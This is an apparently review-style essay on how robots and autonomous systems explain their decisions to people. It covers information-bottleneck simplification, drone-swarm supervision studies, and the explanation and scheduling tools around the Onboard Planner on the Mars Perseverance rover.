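*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) measures how demanding an explanation is in bits of information, which is less crude than counting corrections or words. The paper studies explanations of a reward function, the rule that gives a robot points for being in different situations. A person who understands the rule can predict what the robot will try to do, but a complete table of points may be too much to absorb. The robot can simplify the table by grouping situations and giving one value for each group.

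The information bottleneck is a mathematical method for choosing the groups. It looks for the grouping with the highest value of:

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

X is the original situation, Y is its reward and Z is the group the situation belongs to. I(Y; Z) measures how much the group reveals about the reward, and I(X; Z), the complexity, measures how much detail about the situation the grouping keeps. A higher β favours simpler explanations. Sanneman and colleagues measure what an explanation loses by its distortion, the average squared error when someone predicts the reward from the group alone.

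A small example shows why the choice of groups matters. Suppose four rooms are worth 0.9, 0.7, −0.5 and −0.7 points to a robot:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four rooms together | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| First with third, second with fourth | 1 bit | 0.49 |
| The two good rooms together, the two bad rooms together | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| Every room separate | 2 bits | 0 |

A short explanation, even a single bit, can convey almost as much as a full one if the robot groups rooms with similar values together. If it groups them badly, the explanation is nearly useless.

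Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities correspond to people's understanding and workload. In an online survey with 45 usable responses, participants saw coloured maps that divided a 25-square grid into one to eight regions. They ranked features of the reward by importance, drew the best path they could across the grid and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. Another 45 people did a similar task in which the rewards depended on colours. The researchers deliberately included poor groupings to vary distortion separately from complexity.

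On the grid, people understood less as distortion rose. The correlation between distortion and their rankings was −0.83 when the rewards were scattered at random and −0.97 when they changed smoothly from square to square. Distortion correlated less strongly with the quality of their paths, at −0.68 on the random grid and −0.63 on the smooth one. Workload rose with complexity on the random grid (0.53), but the correlation on the smooth grid was weak and not statistically significant (0.23).

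The colour task gave less support. Distortion still predicted people's rankings, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.40, but not the quality of their paths. One likely reason is that the explanation appeared on a separate chart, so people had to translate it before using it. The links between complexity and workload were also weak, and were significant only in an analysis that combined the data and allowed for individual differences. How a robot displays an explanation may therefore matter as much as how many bits the explanation contains.

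Sanneman and colleagues suggest setting a limit on workload, finding the complexity that corresponds to it, and choosing the explanation with the least distortion at that level. For a robot at work, the designer would first have to measure how complexity relates to workload for the people, display and job in question. The study's participants had no time limit and no other task.

Average error is also a risky measure when one mistake can injure someone. Suppose 24 squares of a floor are worth 1 point each and the last, where the floor has given way, is worth −1. A map that gives every square the average value of 0.92 hides the danger, yet its distortion is only 0.15. A designer could prevent this by requiring the robot to show every dangerous square separately, even if that makes the map more complex.

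## How much detail can people use, and when do they want it?

Most methods for shortening an explanation assume one robot, one decision and a person with time to read. A real search might use four drones, and two might change course within seconds of each other. Their supervisor would then have two explanations to read while watching a map and four camera feeds.

Researchers have judged how much detail helps by asking people which explanation they like and whether they feel they understand the robot, and by testing what they know. These measures can give different results. A supervisor may like a long explanation and feel well informed by it, yet fail to notice what another drone is doing.

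### Two drones explaining themselves at once

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studies DroneResponse, a system in which one person supervises several search drones. The screen shows the drones' paths on a map and their camera images in a side panel. When a drone changes its behaviour, it explains the change without being asked. For example, if it detects mist, it reports that it is flying lower and slower so that its camera can still see the ground.

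In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's first design, a box for each drone showed its action, the reason for it, and the changes in its speed and altitude. When 26 students watched recordings of this display, 83 percent could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time. The researchers therefore added a short label beside each drone on the map that named the event and the drone's action. They also added the camera frames behind the decision to the box, and showed the box only if the drone's confidence was low.

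To test the new design, the researchers showed each of 78 crowd workers one of five recorded missions with simulated drones, each about 90 seconds long. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. Each recording froze after a drone explained itself, and the viewers then described the situation and answered questions about it.

| What happened in the mission | Median workload | Questions workers answered correctly |
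|---|---|---|
| One drone tracks an object that it has mistaken for a person | 66.0 | 23% |
| One drone correctly detects mist | 72.5 | 62.5% |
| One drone finds a person and another wrongly reports mist; brief explanations | 86.0 | 39.5% |
| One drone finds a person and another wrongly reports mist; detailed explanations | 84.5 | 32% |
| One drone replans its route and another asks for manual control after a failure | 74.0 | 49% |

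The third and fourth missions allow a comparison between brief and detailed explanations. Sixty-four percent of workers understood both events and the drones' responses with brief explanations, compared with 48 percent with detailed ones. Only a quarter of those who saw the detailed version noticed that a drone had switched from searching to tracking. Six of the seven experienced viewers followed both drones' actions with brief explanations. With detailed ones, five found the person but were unsure about the other event.

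With about 16 workers per mission, the gap between 64 and 48 percent is two or three people, which is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what viewers reported. Their most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and one experienced viewer had time to read the details for only one drone. Reported workload was about the same in both missions, so the brief version did not make the job feel easier. Workload was lower in the last mission, which also had two events but didn't require people to look back and forth between the map and the camera pictures.

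### Accepting a drone's mistake

The workers did much worse when a drone was wrong. Those who watched the false sighting of a person answered 23 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62.5 percent for those who watched the drone that was right about the mist. Five of the seven experienced viewers also accepted the false sighting. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it.

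Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made the bias worse, but their study cannot show this, because the drones explained themselves in every mission. A fair test would show other people the same false sighting without an explanation. Some workers may also have believed the drone because they had trouble seeing the evidence for themselves. In the mission with the false sighting, 81 percent of the workers looked at the camera picture or wanted to, and ten of their comments were about how hard it was to recognise objects in the video.

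When two drones reported events, only about 20 percent of workers looked at both camera pictures. The detailed boxes helped some people, who used the frames inside them instead of searching the side panel. The evidence may therefore be the most useful detail to keep. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend leaving out operational details, such as speed and altitude, and helping the person check any decision the drone is unsure about.

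People reported about four details correctly however many events there were, which suggests a limit of four pieces of information. That limit probably depends on the questions and the display. If it is four, two drones explaining themselves at once could each give two facts, just enough for the event and the action.

### Full answers, contrastive answers and no answers

Another way to shorten explanations is to use Winikoff's contrastive answers, which give only the reasons that separate the robot's action from an alternative. In his computer test on 1,000 random goal-plan trees, contrastive answers left out more reasons as the full explanation got longer. Their median length stayed roughly the same once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons. A robot with a complicated program can therefore still give short answers if the person asks about one alternative at a time.

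To find out whether people benefit, Winikoff ran an online survey and analysed answers from 104 participants. He randomly gave each participant full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. In one, the pancake robot takes ingredients from a cupboard. Its full explanation is that it has not collected the ingredients, has not collected everything it needs, wants to do so, wants to make pancakes and has all the ingredients at home. The contrastive explanation is only that it has all the ingredients at home.

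People who got contrastive explanations, which were shorter, trusted both robots more than people who got full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations, 3.0 with full ones and 3.33 with none. For the drone, the medians were 3.67, 3.17 and 3.5. The paper is inconsistent about which robot some of the medians belong to. Neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation, so the survey gives no evidence that explaining was better for trust than saying nothing.

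People can prefer a kind of explanation that leaves its readers less confident in the robot. Winikoff also asked whether the robot had done what it should. In two of the six situations, people who had read full explanations were less likely to think so than people who had read no explanation. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and in the other, the drone flew to a charging station after agreeing to guide a rescuer. When all the participants later saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side, they tended to prefer the full one in these same two situations.

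Lower confidence can be reasonable. Someone who learns that the drone is leaving a rescuer because its battery is low may wonder why it accepted the job. The survey treated the robots as trustworthy and asked only for opinions. Participants did not have to predict what a robot would do next or decide whether to intervene, so the results cannot show which explanation would help a supervisor do her job.

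### Explaining what is surprising

If silence is often good enough, a robot needs a way to tell when people want an explanation. Wang and colleagues asked the 33 people in their kitchen-robot survey how surprised they were by each action and whether they wanted an explanation. Across 120 answers, each extra point on a five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95 percent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62).

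In the fitted model, the probability of wanting an explanation is about 42 percent for someone who is not at all surprised, 71 percent for someone one point higher on the surprise scale, and 89 percent for someone in the middle of it. Mild surprise is enough to make most people want an explanation, and many want one even without it. However, Wang and colleagues chose only actions that people would probably not expect, so these figures are weak evidence about routine work.

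In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, 186 participants watched 16 videos showing successful interactions, errors and tasks the robot could not do. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the study found that people expect explanations after errors or unexpected behaviour, but not after routine success. *When, What, and How to Explain?* adds cases where the robot is uncertain about a decision.

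The kitchen survey also shows how people judged too much detail against too little:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive account of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive account of its intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal only | 1.59 |
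| The action only | 1.53 |

Adding an unnecessary detail lowered the rating by about 0.3 points, while leaving out the circumstances lowered it by almost 3. If it is unclear whether a reason is needed, the robot should therefore probably give it, at least when the person has as much time as someone filling in a survey.

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into a program for BDI robots, which decides when to explain and what to include:

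1. For each action, the robot stores a list of the actions that a person would expect to come next. The list may start empty, or with obvious pairs such as opening a door and then going through it.
2. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks whether each action is on the list for the action before it.
3. If an action is missing from the list, the robot marks it for explanation. It also adds the action to the list, so that the same sequence will not trigger an explanation again.
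4. Before carrying out a marked action, the robot collects the conditions that led it to adopt the plan, including those of any larger plan. It then finds the next action that will change one of these conditions.

When the kitchen robot heads for the dishwasher instead of the cups, it explains that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going to open the door. This gives the relevant condition and the action that will change it. The robot can also keep a separate list for each person, since someone who asked for a clean kitchen will understand actions that would puzzle someone who has just walked in.

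This is much simpler than the statistical model that Gong and Zhang used to predict puzzling actions, but the lists record actions but not the reasons for them. Suppose a search drone turns for home because its battery is low, and explains why. On the next flight it turns for home because its camera has failed. The two actions occur in the same order as before, so the program gives no explanation, although the supervisor urgently needs to know about the camera. Storing the reason with each pair of actions would fix this. Wang and colleagues have built a working software prototype but have not tested it on a physical robot or with users.

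### Waiting for a question

A robot could instead stay quiet until somebody asks. It would then not have to predict when people will be surprised, but people often don't ask. Neither policy had a clear advantage in Chiou and colleagues' simulated rescue, though the task was easy and involved one robot. Waiting for questions is riskier with several drones, because a supervisor who misses a change of course can't ask about it.

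People also want to ask about much more than reasons. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions. Of these, 21.4 percent were about details of what the robot had done, 12.6 percent about its abilities, and 10.7 percent about how well the task had gone. Only 9.8 percent were "why" questions, and 28 percent of those named an alternative to what the robot did. A robot that gives contrastive answers, which explain why it did one thing rather than another, will therefore often have to work out the alternative for itself.

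Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question. Questions about possible problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, had the highest average rating, at 4.01 out of 5. "Why" questions had the second lowest, at 3.58. The differences are small, since every category averaged more than 3.5.

Two features of the study probably made "why" questions rank lower than they otherwise would have. The videos showed robots working without obvious trouble, and people mostly want reasons when something surprises them. Wachowiak and colleagues also counted "how did you know?" and "how did you decide?" separately from "why" questions. Together, these make up 21.6 percent of the questions, about the same share as questions about what the robot did. Because the researchers required everyone to write questions, the dataset cannot show how often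 people would ask them unprompted.

Even so, the importance ratings may be useful for robots outside the home. A supervisor might ask a search drone about a possible problem, such as "What will you do if cloud comes down on the ridge?" The drone can answer from the conditions that would cancel its plan, and can do so before take-off, when the supervisor has time to listen.

People's questions varied with what they had already seen. Questions about the details of what the robot had done made up 36 percent of the total after written reports but only 16 percent after videos. A supervisor who returns to a finished job will probably want a record of it, while one who has been watching will have other questions.

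### Before or after a failure

A robot that predicts it will fail can explain the problem before it tries. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared this with explaining after the failure. They filmed a one-armed wheeled robot whose task was to move a screw from a bin to a caddy, a tray for a kit of parts. To make it fail, an experimenter emptied or moved the bin, or put the caddy out of reach.

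One version of the robot reported only that it could not complete its task. Another also explained the failure afterwards, by naming the step that had gone wrong. The early version constantly checked the assumptions behind its plan, such as whether its camera picture was up to date. When one of them failed, it gave the cause and said which step it would be unable to do. Each of 186 online participants watched all three versions, each with a different failure, and chose the cause from a list. The table gives the share who chose correctly:

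| Cause of the failure | Told only that the robot failed | Told afterwards which step failed | Told early, with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Somebody had moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

People understood the failures best with the early explanations, and 127 of the 186 preferred them. Trust averaged 4.47 out of 7 for the robot that explained early, 4.08 for the one that explained afterwards and 3.66 for the one that gave no reason.

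The early explanations also contained different information, so these results do not show that earlier is better. "The bin is empty" would help someone identify the cause whenever they heard it. The participants' ratings show how easily timing and content are confused. The robot spoke at the same point in both late versions, yet people rated its timing as more appropriate when it gave a reason (4.35 against 3.76). To separate the effects, a study would have to test a late explanation that names the cause.

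The empty bin also shows how a true explanation can mislead. The robot is correct when it says it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. But 52 percent of the people who heard the late explanation concluded that the bin held screws the robot had failed to see. Only 5 percent of those who heard no reason made that mistake. A worker who made it might clean the camera instead of adding screws. The brief explanation named the failed step but left out that the bin was empty, which the worker needed to know.

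An early warning gives someone time to refill the bin, a practical advantage that researchers cannot test with a video. It may also interrupt them for a problem that the robot could have solved alone. Several participants thought a delay was reasonable if the robot was using it to look for a solution. For a drone, the choice depends on how much time is left. It can try a second route first if it has battery to spare, but it should report at once if only its partner can prevent a crash.

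### Cases where people wanted more

Some people have rated fuller explanations higher. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a four-legged robot that guides blind people. Twelve participants, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten wearing eye masks, held its harness and followed it along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. The robot described its surroundings aloud in one of three ways:

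| What the robot described | How often | Average satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Every 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and its planned path | Every 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles over a longer period and its planned path | Every 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Adding the path raised satisfaction by 0.44 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Satisfaction fell by 0.48 points with the more frequent messages, and this drop was significant. The version with more frequent messages also used a longer record of obstacles, so message frequency may not explain the whole drop.

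"More detail" here still means a short message, because the researchers limited every message to eight words. A typical one was "Chair on left, moving right." It pairs an event with an action, as DroneResponse's brief labels do, so the two studies agree more than their descriptions suggest. Both favour telling the person what the robot has found and what it will do about it.

The two blind or visually impaired participants did not report the overload that some masked sighted participants felt with frequent messages. Young and colleagues suggest that they needed the extra information to keep track of an unfamiliar place. Two people are too few to settle this, but their response is a reason not to set the amount of detail using only sighted volunteers. Both also said that the robot's definite tone made it seem trustworthy. But satisfaction and trust are poor measures of safety in such a setting,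 because the robot sometimes announced a turn that was not there, and some participants had minor collisions with walls or beams that its software did not detect.

*SHRIMP* (2026) gives a different reason to show more detail. People told a robot in words to do jobs such as setting a table, and in one version they could see and edit the step-by-step plan the system made from their instructions. Nineteen participants said seeing the steps helped them understand the plan, and some felt confused without them. They used the steps to find where the robot's plan differed from what they had meant, and then reworded their instructions. A one-line summary could not have shown them those differences. Someone correcting a plan before it starts needs to see the part that may be wrong, and usually has time to look for it.

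### Fitting the explanation to the person

The same message can be enough for one person and not for another. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), 62 people wrote requests for help with robot failures, and 178 others tried to act on them in four tasks. For 321 requests, the researchers could compare an expert with a novice. On average, the expert succeeded and the novice failed on about 80 of them, while the reverse happened on about 26. Novices also reported a higher average workload than experts (47.4 compared with 37.7).

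Novices and experts who found a request clearer reported less workload (correlations of −0.68 and −0.60, respectively). Clear wording may have made the task easier, but people who found a task hard may also have blamed the wording.

Novices also ask different questions from more experienced people. In Wachowiak and colleagues' dataset, 23.3 percent of the questions from people with little experience of robots were about what the robot had done, and 9.8 percent were about the state of its surroundings. For more experienced people, the figures were 15.7 and 3.1 percent, and more of their questions were about possible problems and how the robot made decisions. A robot could use this difference to choose how much detail to give at first, then adjust it as it learns about the person.

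*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes how a kitchen robot might do this over weeks or months. The robot keeps a record of what it has told each user. A language model then removes details the user probably already knows from each new explanation, and may refer back to the earlier conversation. The evaluation used synthetic data, so it does not show whether people remember the details the robot leaves out. Forgetting would be a serious risk with a search drone, because a supervisor who heard about the battery reserve three weeks ago may not remember it when it matters.

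*The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022) tested adaptation with people. In a preliminary survey, participants ranked explanation styles for the main situations in a simulated rescue. Another 46 people then led a rescue team that included a software agent. For some, the agent used the style ranked best for a team leader in each situation, while for the others it picked styles at random.

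People trusted the adapted agent more, found it easier to understand and were more satisfied with its explanations. Their performance and situation awareness were not significantly better. Random styles are also a weak baseline, because an agent that keeps changing how it explains itself may be confusing. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether adapting the style is better than using one good style throughout.

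### Time pressure and the number of robots

In Kap's study, people felt they understood the agent better but did no better at the job, so ratings cannot stand in for performance. Most of the evidence favouring particular explanations consists of such ratings. Where researchers checked what people knew, naming the cause of a failure made a large difference, while brief explanations for two drones made a smaller and less certain one. These findings are compatible, since a brief explanation can still name the cause.

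Time pressure may account for much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose a supervisor reads four words a second, and each drone explains itself once every two minutes. Her reading time in each two-minute period would be:

| | One drone | Four drones | Eight drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-word explanations | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 10-word explanations | 2.5 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |

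With one drone, the longer explanation takes her an extra 7.5 seconds to read, which is worthwhile if it contains a reason she would otherwise miss. With eight drones, the longer explanations take up two thirds of her time and leave little for the map and the cameras. These figures are averages, and the load is higher when several messages arrive together. If four drones meet the same bank of mist, they may all explain themselves at once. She would need 40 seconds to read their messages, and by then the first might be out of date.

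This would explain why people filling in a survey hardly minded an unnecessary detail, while people watching several drones felt overwhelmed. It remains a hypothesis because none of these experiments varied explanation length, number of robots and available time together, and the studies also differed in their displays, tasks and participants.

If the hypothesis is right, a system with several drones has to decide which explanation the supervisor sees first. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest prioritising decisions that are uncertain or could jeopardise the mission. A possible sighting of the walker would come before a report of mist. One of their experienced viewers thought mist did not need an alert at all, but mist can hide a person from a camera, so the system should keep the report and show it again before the supervisor marks that ground as searched.

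## How do operators find out why the Perseverance rover changed its schedule?

The people who operate Perseverance, NASA's Mars rover, learn about most schedule changes hours after they happen, when the rover's data reach Earth. They then have most of a working day to study the data and prepare the next plan, whereas the supervisor of a search drone may have only seconds to understand a change. The operators have time for a long explanation, but the rover can send only a limited amount of data.

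For more than two and a half years after landing in February 2021, Perseverance followed a master sequence, a list of commands that started each activity at a fixed time. Operators could not predict exactly how long an activity would take, so they allowed extra time for each one. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) cites data from the earlier Curiosity rover, whose activities took on average 28 percent less time than predicted. A rover that finishes early under a fixed schedule waits for the next command, and its battery drains during the wait because the computer uses more energy than the power source supplies.

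On 5 October 2023, the mission put a program called the Onboard Planner in control of Perseverance's schedule. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly since then.

### What operators specify and what the planner decides

Operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) still choose the rover's activities, such as photographing a rock or driving to the next one. They send a list of up to 100. As Parjan and Gaines explain in *In OBP We Trust*, the list contains constraints instead of fixed times. For each activity, operators specify:

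- its priority and expected duration
- when it may start, and when the rover must cut it off
- which other activities must finish or succeed first
- which equipment it needs, and which parts the rover must heat
- how much power it will use and how much data it will produce.

They also set limits for the whole plan, such as a minimum battery charge. The planner decides when each activity starts, when to heat the equipment and when the rover sleeps to recharge.

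The planner works through the activities in order of priority. For each one, it finds the times that satisfy every constraint, given the activities it has already placed. It adds any heating and waking time, checks the battery and places the activity. If it finds no suitable time, it leaves the activity out. It does not backtrack, so it never moves an activity it has already placed during the same run.

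Suppose two activities each need the rover's arm for an hour. The higher-priority one can start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00, but the other can start only at 10:00. If the planner puts the higher-priority activity at 10:00, it has to leave out the other. A person would see that starting the higher-priority activity at 11:00 makes room for both. To understand why an activity was left out, the operator therefore needs to know both its constraints and which activities the planner had already placed.

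JPL accepted this weakness because the rover's computer is slow. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the scheduler runs several thousand times slower on the rover than on a typical laptop, partly because it has to share the processor. Backtracking would have made each run much longer. Without it, runs averaged six seconds in the first year, according to *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025).

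### What triggers a new schedule and what the commit window fixes

The planner includes a scheduler, which makes the schedule, and a plan controller, which carries it out. The controller can make small changes without a new schedule. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller can start it early. If the camera mast is still too cold, the controller can delay the pictures. If the delay becomes too long, the controller vetoes the activity, and the scheduler has to look for another time.

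Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, list the events that trigger a full rescheduling:

- a new plan takes effect, or the rover wakes up
- the controller vetoes an activity, or an activity fails or overruns its cutoff
- an activity ends much earlier or later than scheduled
- a timer runs out, roughly once an hour while the rover is awake.

The rover keeps working while the scheduler runs, and an activity scheduled for the current moment would miss its start time before the new schedule was ready. The scheduler therefore allows no new starts during a short period called the commit window. If the window lasts 60 seconds and rescheduling begins at 10:00:00, the new schedule cannot start anything new before 10:01:00. If the old schedule had a picture at 10:00:30, the rover has already committed to it, and the controller takes over.

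The window fixes what the rover will try next but doesn't guarantee success. The controller still checks the conditions for the picture and can delay or veto it. The window is always the same length. JPL engineers developed a model that could have adjusted it to the expected computing time, but they decided that the gain did not justify the extra software and testing.

This commitment serves only the software, because a radio signal takes minutes to travel between the planets and nobody on Earth could act on a promise that lasts seconds. Operators rely on the constraints they wrote. If they allow a drive to start only between 11:00 and 13:00, the planner cannot move it to 14:00. According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025), the team reassured scientists before the change that, although the planner could adjust times, they would still control what each activity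 did and when it was allowed to happen.

By December 2025, the planner had carried out over 400 plans covering more than 700 Martian days, or sols. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that it revised its schedule an average of 16 times a day. Reich and Chien give a range of 5 to 55 scheduling runs per sol. Some runs may change very little, since the timer triggers them even when everything is going to plan. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity, paper finds* (2026) puts the planner's gain in science productivity at more than 10 percent. This figure does not measure the benefit of the tools that explain the planner.

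### Finding the point where an activity stops fitting

Operators can find many problems before they send a plan to the rover. They enter activities and constraints in a planning tool called COCPIT, then run Copilot, a ground-based scheduler that uses the same core algorithm as the rover. If Copilot leaves out an activity, COCPIT links to Crosscheck, a tool that shows why. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes this process.

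Crosscheck first looks for the earliest step in the priority order at which the activity fails to fit. Suppose some pictures rank 17th, and Copilot could not place them after the 16 activities ahead of them. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only some of those 16:

| Activities placed before the pictures | Do the pictures fit? | Where the conflict begins |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | Yes | Somewhere from the 9th to the 16th |
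| First 12 | No | Somewhere from the 9th to the 12th |
| First 10 | Yes | At the 11th or 12th |
| First 11 | No | At the 11th |

This is a binary search, which halves the range of possibilities with each run, and four runs are enough here. The planner then knows that the 11th activity took the last suitable time and that changing only the 12th to 16th would not help.

The method assumes that once the pictures stop fitting, adding more activities will not make them fit again. This is usually reasonable, because each added activity uses time or energy. However, one activity can also help another, for instance by stowing the drill. Crosscheck therefore ignores a requirement such as "the drill must be stowed" until the partial plan includes every higher-priority activity that could meet it. Shared heating could still, in principle, cause the search to miss the earliest failure. If an activity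 warms a part that the pictures also need, the pictures might fail to fit at one step, fit at the next and fail again later.

### Finding the smallest set of constraints that conflict

Crosscheck then looks at the constraints that stopped the activity from fitting at that step. For each one, it lists the periods long enough for the whole activity, which the developers call valid intervals. Suppose the pictures take one hour, and these are the only hours that satisfy each constraint:

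| Constraint | First possible hour | Second possible hour |
|---|---|---|
| The light is suitable | 9–10 | 12–13 |
| The camera mast is free | 9–10 | 15–16 |
| The pictures do not clash with a radio pass | 12–13 | 15–16 |

Crosscheck checks the constraints one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and stops when it finds a combination with no common time. Each constraint allows two hours by itself. The pairs also work:

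- Light and mast share 9–10.
- Light and radio share 12–13.
- Mast and radio share 15–16.

No time fits all three constraints, so the smallest conflicting set contains all of them. It would be wrong to blame only the light and the mast, because both allow 9–10. The search drone had the same kind of conflict when its battery could cover any two of three goals, but not all three.

The table also shows how to fix the problem. Each constraint rules out the one hour that the other two both allow. The pictures would fit if the scientists accepted the light at 15–16, if the mast became free at 12–13, or if the rover could take pictures during the radio pass at 9–10. Relaxing a single constraint works only at the hour which that constraint alone rules out. If the scientists accepted the light at 11–12, for example, the pictures would still not fit.

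Crosscheck guides the planner towards these changes by showing the conflicting constraints and their valid intervals. In 2020, it did not yet suggest specific changes, which Agrawal and colleagues listed as future work. Planners have to know which constraints they can realistically relax. According to Yelamanchili and colleagues, planners cannot move a radio pass, but they can often widen the period in which an activity may start. They can also change the constraints on the activity that got in the way, or on earlier activities that determined its place in the schedule. For the pictures, they would probably accept the afternoon light or move whatever needs the mast at noon.

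Some activities have a common time but still can't be scheduled once the scheduler accounts for heating, sleep and energy. Crosscheck then reports which limit each possible start time would break. If the problem is energy, it lists everything that used the battery beforehand, largest first. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, warming the parts that drive the rover used about 232 watt-hours and warming the arm about 162, while keeping the computer awake used only 3. A planner looking for a wasteful activity might have overlooked the heating, which the scheduler adds automatically.

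The energy list can also include activities that did not cause the shortage. If the battery was full at noon, activities before noon cannot have caused a shortage at 15:00. The 2020 version still listed those earlier activities, but its developers planned to remove them from the list.

### The cost of finding a short explanation

In the worst case, every combination of constraints except the full set has a common time. With n constraints there are 2ⁿ combinations, and Crosscheck repeats some of its work for larger combinations, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to n × 2ⁿ. Twenty constraints would give more than a million combinations.

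The rover's problem is much smaller. Crosscheck groups the constraints into seven types, which gives at most 127 combinations to check. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never saw a smallest conflict with more than three constraints, and there are only 63 combinations of one, two or three types. The team knew of a faster algorithm, but this step did not limit Crosscheck's speed.

A short explanation can create extra rounds of work for the planner. If Crosscheck finds a conflicting pair, it stops without looking for a separate conflict among three other constraints. The planner sees the second conflict only after fixing the first and running the scheduler again. The priority search has a similar limit. Once the planner has moved the activity ranked 11th, the one ranked 14th may block the pictures. Extra rounds are acceptable for someone with hours to finish a plan, but a drone's supervisor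 might have time for only one round.

The science planners who tried Crosscheck before landing liked it. The developers held weekly sessions in which planners built plans and diagnosed the failures. The planners could usually tell what to change from the short notes attached to the missing activity. They found some of the vocabulary unfamiliar, including "valid intervals", and needed to know that the scheduler works in order of priority. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that new users would need more training. The feedback came from the tool's intended users doing realistic work, but the paper gives no success rates or times and does not compare planning with and without Crosscheck.

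### A summary from Mars and a full trace on Earth

Crosscheck explains the schedule made on Earth, which may not be the one the rover follows. If a drive ends 40 minutes early, the rover makes a new schedule that Copilot never produced. Under the old system, operators could read the plan they had sent to find out what the rover had done and when. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) warn in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* that the rover's activities and their timing can now differ greatly from the ground schedule.

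A complete account of every change would use too much of the radio link. Suppose the rover has 20 activities to schedule, checks seven types of constraint for each and reschedules 16 times in a day. It could produce up to 2,240 lists of valid intervals, not counting heating or energy. Reich and Chien describe a balance between seeing how the planner works and leaving room for other data.

The rover therefore sends a PlanSummary. This contains a snapshot of the whole schedule, the state of each activity, and the conditions at the start and end of the scheduling run. It leaves out most of the steps in between. When engineers need those steps, they recover them on Earth:

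1. They take the starting conditions that the rover recorded for the run.
2. They give these conditions to a diagnostic tool called test_gen, which runs the planner's own scheduling code.
3. The tool records every step and reconstructs the planner's forecasts of energy, peak power and equipment use.

The rover needs to send only the inputs and outputs of each scheduling run, because a computer on Earth can repeat the calculation. Engineers can then get a complete explanation without the rover having to transmit it, and they can choose which of the day's runs to explain.

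Rerunning the scheduler requires the right version of the code and all the starting conditions that affected the result. Engineers can check the rerun by comparing its schedule with the one in the summary. If the two differ, something is missing or wrong. Even a perfect rerun explains only the scheduler's decision. For example, it can show that a long drive left no time for pictures, but engineers need other data to find out why the drive took so long.

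Operators can answer many questions without a rerun. In one test that Parjan and Gaines describe, activity C could run only if activity A succeeded. The engineers made A fail, and the planner dropped C from the next schedule. Activities D and E still ran, because the engineers had allowed each to run if the activity before it had finished or was not in the schedule. Someone who knew these rules could explain the change just by seeing that A had failed.

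An activity can also be missing from the morning's first schedule for the harmless reason that the planner may not have considered it yet. To save time, the planner considers only some of the activities on its list at once and adds others as it completes the first ones.

Engineers described these tools in early 2025, when the mission was using the Onboard Planner as its normal way of working:

| Tool | When operators use it | What it provides |
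|---|---|---|
| COCPIT | While writing the plan | A place to enter activities and constraints |
| Copilot | Before sending the plan | A schedule made with the same core algorithm as the rover's |
| Crosscheck | Before sending the plan | The reason an activity is missing from Copilot's schedule |
| SSim | Before sending the plan | A simulated day, including rescheduling |
| SP Dashboard | Before sending the plan and after data arrive | The schedule as it changes through the simulated or real day |
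| AutoRML | After data arrive | A copy of the plan with times that match the rover's latest schedule |
| test_gen | When the summary is not enough | Every step of a scheduling run |

Crosscheck and Copilot were in use long before the Onboard Planner took control. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that operators were using both every day by March 2021. Agrawal and colleagues had expected Crosscheck to analyse the rover's own schedules later, but Connell and colleagues describe it as explaining the ground schedule, while separate tools process the data from Mars.

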